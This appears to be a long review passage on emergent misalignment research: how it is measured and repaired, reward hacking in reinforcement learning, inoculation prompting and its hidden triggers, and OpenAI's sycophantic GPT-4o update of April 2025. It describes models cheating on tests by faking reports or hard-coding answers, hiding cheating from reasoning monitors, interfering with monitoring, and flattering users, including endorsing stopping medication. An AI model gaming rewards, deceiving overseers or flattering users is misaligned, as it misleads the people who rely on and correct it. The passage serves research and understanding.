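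The judge and its cutoff can matter just as much. *Position* rescored the same answers from a model trained on bad legal advice. The misalignment rate was 26.9 percent when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.0 percent when a score of exactly 30 also counted. Judges often give round scores, so many answers land exactly on the cutoff. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, removed this problem and produced a rate of 32.7 percent under either rule. Averaging doesn't remove differences between judges. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.7 to 8.0 percent under the same rule.

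A comparison between two models can hold even when the rates are unreliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined 75 pairs of training runs in which a second round of training was meant to change a misaligned model. More than 96 percent of the pairs changed in the same direction at every cutoff the researchers tried between 20 and 40. If the same judge scores both versions, a developer can therefore trust a finding that a model has become worse more than any particular figure for how bad it is.

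Even a perfectly measured rate says little about what a model does wrong. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items, and for each fine-tuned model it leaves out those on the subject of the training data. The benchmark compares the rate $r$ of a behavior before and after fine-tuning by

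$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For instance, a rise from 60 to 80 percent gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 40 percentage points. This matters most for deception, since the original models already had rates of 46 to 70 percent.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and also asked the resulting 104 models the eight standard questions. The standard rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a much poorer guide to which behaviors had changed. When two models had identical standard rates, their largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what chance would produce. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code and bad mathematics each led to a standard rate of zero, so a developer who used only the standard questions would have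 cleared both datasets. Yet the average shift was 0.18 for discrimination after training on insecure code and 0.31 for deception after training on bad mathematics.

Susceptibility varied widely between models. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The earlier finding that larger models are more susceptible may therefore hold within a model family but not across families. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may also be due to the training method, because the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one random seed, so another run could change some of these results.

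A model that loses ability can also appear misaligned, because it gives more wrong answers and a judge can mistake an error for a lie. Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible model, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so part of its shift may not be misalignment. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but shifted far less, which suggests that lost ability alone doesn't explain the effect. Researchers usually leave out incoherent answers as a precaution, but the measured rates then describe only the remaining answers. This affects the results for Qwen3-8B, whose share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points.

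### Repairing a misaligned model

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent, which represented a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5 percent. The exact number of examples is unclear, since the paper gives both 120 and 200 and the steps add up to 140, but all three figures are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment.

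The repair was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another subject seems to suppress the spread of bad behavior more than it suppresses the insecure coding itself. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors were still above their original level after 180 steps.

Another apparent repair, the quick recovery that Rao and colleagues first saw, depended on the length of the safe answers. The repaired model had also seemed immune to a second round of training on risky financial advice, but after they corrected for length, the second round misaligned it again. They used only one model and eight questions, so their result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues', but it shows that repair experiments have to control for answer length.

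A model may also seem repaired when it is not. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study of conditional misalignment by Dubiński and others, in which some interventions produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. Nadaf tried three kinds of direct edits to the finished weights, and none removed the tendency toward misalignment.

An operator can instead correct a model while it runs. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, extracted an honesty direction $v$, scaled to length 1, from a well-behaved model. Their method checks how strongly each token's internal state $h$ points in that direction and intervenes only below a threshold $m$:

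$$h' = h + (s - h \cdot v)\,v \quad \text{if } h \cdot v < m$$

The correction raises the state to a target value $s$ at selected tokens and leaves the others unchanged. This selective steering reportedly restored honesty in an emergently misaligned model and preserved general abilities better than adding the same amount to every token. The model's weights don't change, so the misalignment returns if the operator turns the correction off.

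### What prediction before training would offer

Li and colleagues' distance would take a developer little compute to calculate, because the original model has to process each training prompt and each candidate test question only once. The developer could then concentrate testing on the questions closest to the training data. The eight standard questions may well be far from a dataset of code or tables, in which case a low rate on them would be weak evidence of safety.

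Li and colleagues calculate the distance from the prompts alone, so it can't show whether a dataset is harmful. Rao and colleagues' risky and safe financial advice used the same questions, so both would produce the same distances, although only the risky advice made the model misaligned. A ranking of questions also doesn't predict how bad the answers will be. EMERGE found shifts from almost zero to more than one half under the same training procedure.

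Predictions for individual questions are weaker. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal states before fine-tuning to predict its later score on each question, and explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation. They had to fit their formula to scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer couldn't apply it to a new dataset without first training and testing a model. Distance also failed to predict the effect of paraphrases and added tokens. Li and colleagues did better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores, which gave correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but this method also requires a fine-tuned model.

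Nadaf's first-step measurement doesn't require a completed training run, and it predicted fairly well which questions would later get more misaligned answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But it did so for the educational data as well as for the insecure code. It mostly captured how easily the answers to a question shift under any training.

A check shortly after training may be more informative. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5 percent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. All of these methods require access to a model's internal states. A model's publisher has that access, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but a customer who fine-tunes through a company's service usually sees only the model's answers.

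## Reward hacking in training, and one line of prompt that changes its effects

Many companies use reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where software tests the model's code and rewards code that passes. A model can sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring to collect the reward without solving the task, for example by writing a program that ends with a success signal before any test has run. This is called reward hacking. A changed reward can also alter a shipped product, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but cheating on programming tests is easier to count. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's production training environments also became misaligned on tests unrelated to programming.

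### How the models learned to cheat

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes Anthropic's procedure and repeats it on open models. Anthropic continued training a base model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. It then gave the model a short warm-up on programming transcripts from an earlier production run and trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with three known loopholes. The model could end the program early, return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or alter the test report to show "passed". In another version, the researchers described the loopholes in the system prompt instead of teaching them through documents.

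Golechha and colleagues tested both versions on four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights. They dropped easy problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of the rest, so an honest solution rarely earned the reward. Passing the tests counted four times as much toward the reward as writing the reasoning in the right format. When the system prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not.

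The researchers then tested the models on questions and scenarios unrelated to the programming tasks. A strict judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clearly bad intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. These are the rates for the Olmo models that had learned the loopholes from documents:

| Model | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Questions about alignment | Interfering with monitoring | Framing a colleague |
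|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

A developer who asked only the questions from the insecure-code study would have measured at most 3.5 percent. Cheating doesn't explain all of these figures. When the researchers ran the same training with the loopholes closed, the larger Olmo model was significantly less misaligned, but the smaller one still drifted slightly toward misalignment. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. When the researchers combined documents and hints, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

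When $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, was zero, the Olmo models wrote about the cheat in their reasoning. When $\beta$ was 0.02, they were less misaligned but cheated about as often. More of their reasoning also described an honest attempt at the problem, so a person who monitored only the reasoning could have missed the cheating. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused the differences.

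OpenAI found a milder version of the spread when Wang and colleagues followed a model from the o3-mini family as it learned to cheat on programming tests. The model became more deceptive about tools during training, while a comparison model became less so.

The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. Taylor and others (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and the models became broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. A control dataset of very similar examples without the cheating did not cause misalignment.

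These experiments show what can happen once a model cheats, but they don't measure how often a model starts to cheat without help. Anthropic taught its models the loopholes or described them in the prompt, and Golechha and colleagues built the loopholes into their tasks. They also tested most models just after cheating had peaked. However, a model can memorize three tricks without learning to look for tricks in general, and Golechha and colleagues suspect that a greater variety of tricks would cause more misalignment. The misalignment rates could therefore be higher or lower than in an ordinary production run.

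### Repaired in chat, still misaligned in agent tasks

Anthropic took the models that had learned to cheat and gave them ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of answering a question.

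Dubiński and colleagues produced similar gaps with much smaller differences between tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 75 percent insecure code may therefore apply only to tests that don't resemble the training data.

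Good examples worked better when they came after the bad ones. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the Python instruction and almost never without it. Far less misalignment remained than in Anthropic's models, but Dubiński and colleagues tested the retrained model only with questions, not with agent tasks.

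### A line that permits the exploit

Another remedy in Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting, changed only the instructions and left the tasks, loopholes and rewards the same. A developer adds a line permitting or requesting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then removes it after training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment in Anthropic's models by 75 to 90 percent.

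*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives the text of such a prompt, which describes the loopholes and then says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The prompt adds that cheating will help the developers find weak training tasks and therefore counts as helpful. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect a model from the misalignment that follows reward hacking.

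*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title as Tan and colleagues', tested whether such a line can prevent the cheating itself. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the result of the one visible test. For example, if the task is to add two numbers and the test uses 2 and 3, the solution just returns 5. They added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that passes only that test, then left it out when they evaluated the model.

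With two of the four wordings, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than the original model, even though every solution in its training data was a cheat. Apparently it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. All four wordings worked better than leaving the line out of training and then instructing the trained model to write a general solution. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with an inoculating sentence in the prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it.

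Small differences in wording can greatly change how well the method works. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user is always right, which tends to make a model sycophantic. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice prevented almost all the misalignment from insecure code, while prompts mentioning only evil prevented somewhat less. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), models often didn't show the bad behavior when given inoculation prompts before training, so the researchers tried ten rephrasings and chose one about a "villainous and wicked advisor".

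The best public attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result did not clearly succeed. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six variants of the system prompt, including ones that requested cheating, permitted it, forbade it or called it misaligned. The model learned to cheat with all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. On the tests about monitoring and about framing a colleague, misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But they tested only one small model and trained it with the penalty that seems to reduce misalignment, so there may have been little misalignment for inoculation to prevent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and others in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

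### Why permission may help

Tan and colleagues think that the added line makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The simplest case is a choice between a cheat and an honest answer. If the model gives the cheat a score $z$ and a probability $p$, one training example of the cheat pushes the score up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

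If the cheat has a probability of 1 percent, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to cheat has raised the probability to 90 percent, the push is 0.10, so the weights change less.

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. Common methods sample a group of answers to the same task and reinforce each answer according to $r_i - \bar r$, its reward minus the group's average. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a cheat that succeeds while the other nine answers fail gets a difference of 0.9. If all ten answers cheat successfully, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

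Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In four experiments, prompts that made the original model misbehave more also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But inoculation also worked on the Qwen model trained on hard-coded solutions, which had never cheated before training even when instructed to, and lower surprise at the start of training can't explain that result.

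MacDiarmid and others think the effect arises because cheating goes together with other bad conduct in the pretraining text, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on more of that conduct. Telling the model that cheating is allowed breaks this association. This fits what Tan and colleagues saw after training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once the line was removed, their models rarely gave misaligned answers, but they still showed the narrow behavior from the training data, including reward hacking. The explanation would also help explain the weak results with Olmo, since Golechha and colleagues suspect that open models associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does.

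A third explanation is that a model ties whatever it learns to any fixed prompt that was present during training. Riché and Warncke argue that this accounts for part of the effect, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. It is probably not the largest part, because Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the errors in the code, and it had no effect.

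### Triggers that remain

A model trained with inoculation can still show the bad behavior when given the right prompt. Dubiński and colleagues applied inoculation to the dataset of facts that match Adolf Hitler, using "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt in training. In nine of ten runs, the models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, compared with 31 percent of the time for models trained without inoculation. With the training prompt, they did so nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close copies of it brought the persona back. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested also had a trigger, giving misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

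Anthropic's measured reduction of 75 to 90 percent doesn't cover this risk, because the company tested its models without the inoculation prompt. Its models did learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning, two features of training that seem to weaken such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both in supervised fine-tuning, with an inoculation prompt that told models to answer trivia questions incorrectly. When they tested GPT-4.1 with that prompt, 21.6 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned after training on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B, compared with 11.6 percent after training on wrong answers it had written itself. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement when trained on its own wrong answers.

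For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 percent after training on answers without reasoning and 3.1 percent after training on new data that included the reasoning. Most of this drop may come from something other than the reasoning text, since the rate was only 6.3 percent when that text was removed from the new data.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring a behavior back tend to put the model into an internal state close to the one it had during training. This similarity predicts which prompts will act as triggers better than similar wording does, though the study covered only Qwen2.5 models and two behaviors. Some triggers could easily occur in normal use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behavior to an invented word for a quarantined environment. A system prompt with a cue about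 a sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers often run agents, then raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.38.

The method can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behavior. One of the two, Qwen 2.5, also followed harmful instructions more often. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Developers also have to know about an unwanted behavior in advance to write a prompt for it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the behavior by adding clean examples under other prompts, including some that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

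Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in products despite these open problems. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the company's risk reports describe the technique in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the triggers. Anthropic knows which lines it added, so it can test a model with those lines, with their opposites and in agent tasks. Outside evaluators can run these tests only if Anthropic tells them the wording.

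## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. The update was supposed to make better use of user feedback, saved memories and fresher data. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, as the BBC's Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

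OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The public examples come from users. One wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication with the words "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Screenshots collected by Gerken seem to show it praising a user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that when a user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of three cows and two cats, the model answered, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing." Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both a god and a prophet.

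People post the most striking answers they get, so these examples can't show how common such answers were. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. Neither of its two posts about the episode included a sycophancy score for the update, so the size of the effect is unknown, although it was large enough for many users to notice within days. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It said she could be one in a metaphorical sense, but that there was no evidence she was literally one.

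### How the rewards combined

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user who has just been praised for stopping their medication may well click thumbs-up, and that rating can't reflect harm that follows weeks later.

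In its second post, on May 2, OpenAI reported that it had tested several changes separately and that each had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. Saved memories can also make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that they increase it broadly.

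An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. A user plans to quit their job to sell an untested product. The model can give a candid answer that points out the risk or a flattering one that calls the plan brave. The candid answer gets 0.9 from the primary signal and 0.6 from a friendliness signal, while the flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. With the primary signal weighted at 60 percent and friendliness at 40 percent, the candid answer scores higher overall.

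The developer then tries two changes. The first adds a signal that predicts thumbs-up clicks and gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. It gets 10 percent of the total weight, and the other two weights shrink in proportion. The second change makes the primary and friendliness signals equally important. These are the total rewards, again with invented numbers:

| Training setup | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
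|---|---|---|
| Original two signals | 0.780 | 0.680 |
| With the thumbs-up signal | 0.742 | 0.702 |
| With equal weights | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| With both changes | 0.715 | 0.720 |

Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but with both, training favors the flattering one. To see why, let $m$ be the candid answer's lead under the old signals and $t$ the flattering answer's lead under the new one. Adding the new signal with weight $w$ reverses the order if

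$$(1-w)\,m < w\,t, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w > \frac{m}{m+t}$$

Here $t$ is 0.5. With the original weights, $m$ is 0.10, so the thumbs-up signal must make up more than 16.7 percent of the total weight to reverse the order. With equal weights, $m$ falls to 0.05 and the threshold falls to 9.1 percent. A thumbs-up weight of 10 percent therefore reverses the order only when combined with the second change, so a developer who tests the two changes separately won't see the reversal.

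OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and outsiders can't check it without the reward signals and their weights. The company didn't report an experiment in either post in which it removed only the thumbs-up signal, which would show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. The two posts also aren't fully consistent. In the first, OpenAI described user ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in the second, it described the reward signal based on them as an addition. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the ratings seemed to be new as a reward, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

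Research on open models suggests that user ratings aren't where most sycophancy comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. One of their tests measured how often a model sides with the opinion a user has just expressed:

| Model | First phase of training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
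|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, which teaches a model to favor the answers that raters preferred. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that a developer's choice of training data may matter more than users' preferences. OLMo's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference training, in a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify.

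The study doesn't refute OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, because its models are small and none of them learned from ChatGPT's ratings. Its findings also fit part of that account. If a model already tends to agree with people before any preference training, a developer needs something to restrain that tendency, and weakening that restraint could have a large effect.

### How the update passed review

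OpenAI's review began with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users' emotional reliance on them, but it hadn't yet made that work part of the release process.

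OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A person who asks for approval to stop taking medication isn't malicious, so a test made of forbidden requests would miss the problem, just as it can miss emergent misalignment. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it didn't report the April update's results. It measured hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block releases.

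Experienced employees also talked to the model. Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had already been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

In the last check, an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings. If a reward makes a model better at pleasing people in the moment, the model will do better on such a test whether it has become more useful or just more flattering.

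OpenAI then launched the update because automated evaluations and A/B tests were favorable, even though a few testers were uneasy. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' concerns. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test with its public commitment to "rigorous measurement" and argues that the company released the update prematurely.

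Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. In a later article, Adler wrote that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy but that their absence only partly explained what happened, and he asked what such tests would have shown. Test results help only if the developer has decided beforehand which ones would stop a release.

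### The promised reforms

OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before deployment. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or testers' impressions. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes had included too little detail. It promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. It also promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities.

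OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-5 in August 2025, includes sycophancy tests that compare the new models with the most recent GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common from the fast version than from GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

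OpenAI achieved this improvement partly by adding another reward, based on scoring answers for sycophancy during training. It did this in post-training because it considered system prompts less effective. The company didn't say whether the same scoring tool produced the test results. If it did, the model was trained on the same measure used to test it, and part of the improvement could be flattery that the tool doesn't detect. The baseline was a later GPT-4o rather than the April update, so the figures don't show how sycophantic the April version was.

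OpenAI has also published test results for smaller updates. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, having worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August 15. OpenAI created new evaluation sets for the launch, including one on emotional reliance, which had still been a research project in April. The addendum appeared on October 27, more than three weeks after the update's release, so it couldn't warn users in advance.

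OpenAI also rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 after a measurable increase in content flags, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders would find it much harder to verify whether OpenAI keeps its promise to stop a launch when testers feel uneasy, because the public rarely learns about updates that a company decides not to release.

### Outside measurements

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, a language model played a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behavior (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four kinds of good behavior, such as disagreeing or pointing the user to outside help. In the ordinary chat interface,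 GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5, weighted by severity. The difference is in the same direction as in OpenAI's figures. However, GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely disagreed with the user.

Most researchers test models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI offered API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that were supposed to match the ones in ChatGPT, but they behaved differently. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the chat interface, where it also pointed users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat better through the API. A test that used only the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a larger comparison with 1,000 prompts, also found differences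 between the API and the chat interface.

When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behavior had reversed. They had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall good and bad behavior. Small differences therefore mean little, but a threefold difference is hard to attribute to the graders, especially since the main results held whether a human or a language model did the grading.

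Sycophancy hasn't clearly declined across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined models by release date and found that all of them gave more arguments for a person's view than against it. The trend since 2024 is slightly upward but not statistically significant.

Such comparisons depend on what counts as sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes protecting a person's self-image when criticism would be more helpful, and it found that models do this far more often than humans. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that this test can penalize a model for ordinary kindness. If someone says colleagues humiliated them for believing the earth is flat, a good answer can sympathize with them over the humiliation and still say the earth is round.

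Pulipaka and colleagues built a test that separately scores whether a model yields to the user and how suitably it responds to the user's feelings. A simulated user applies pressure over five messages, for example by insisting, citing seniority or describing distress. A model passes if it changes its mind because the user supplies good new evidence, but fails if it gives in to insistence alone. Under sustained pressure, the eight models tested either yielded or, when instructed to prioritize accuracy, became cold and dismissive. A developer who rewards only low sycophancy could therefore end up with a cold model that scores better. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by favoring scenarios that a DeepSeek model had failed, so the results show weaknesses more than everyday failure rates.

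### Lawsuits and the end of GPT-4o

Yang and colleagues mention reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that people have linked to chatbot sycophancy and that have since led to lawsuits against OpenAI. They connect these cases with sycophancy in general, not with the April update, which was in use for less than a week. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 legal filing, Raine and Raine, for the claim that the GPT-5 system card shows badly inadequate testing for the behaviors behind such tragedies. The filing presents one side's case, so it doesn't establish what caused any of these deaths.

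The rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, and many of them grew very attached to the model. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, users protested until the company brought it back, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI later acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

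The protests make user feedback harder to interpret. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that people valued what had developed through long use and often doubted that a newer model could replace it. OpenAI, meanwhile, said that one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was that it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. A thumbs-up can come from someone the model has helped or from someone who depends on it too much, and a reward signal based on clicks doesn't distinguish between them.

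Researchers can no longer examine the later versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The company offered them under a single name, chatgpt-4o-latest, which it removed on February 17, 2026. It had planned to release the March 2025 improvements as a dated model that would stay fixed, but according to Wu, the most recent fixed version still dates from November 2024. Without a preserved copy, outsiders can't run the tests that OpenAI omitted in April 2025.

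### A reward that spread goblins

One of the remedies OpenAI had promised, a choice of personalities, later led to another side effect. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. Test scores and training measurements did not reveal the change. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and when OpenAI investigated, a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it.

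The cause became clearer after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures increased again. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI had also trained the personality with a separate reward signal. When the company compared answers to the same task, the signal tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

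OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training continued, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks that reinforcement learning spread the pattern to answers given without the prompt, and that later training strengthened it. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on such examples uses these words more often, and its answers can then add more of them to the next round of training data.

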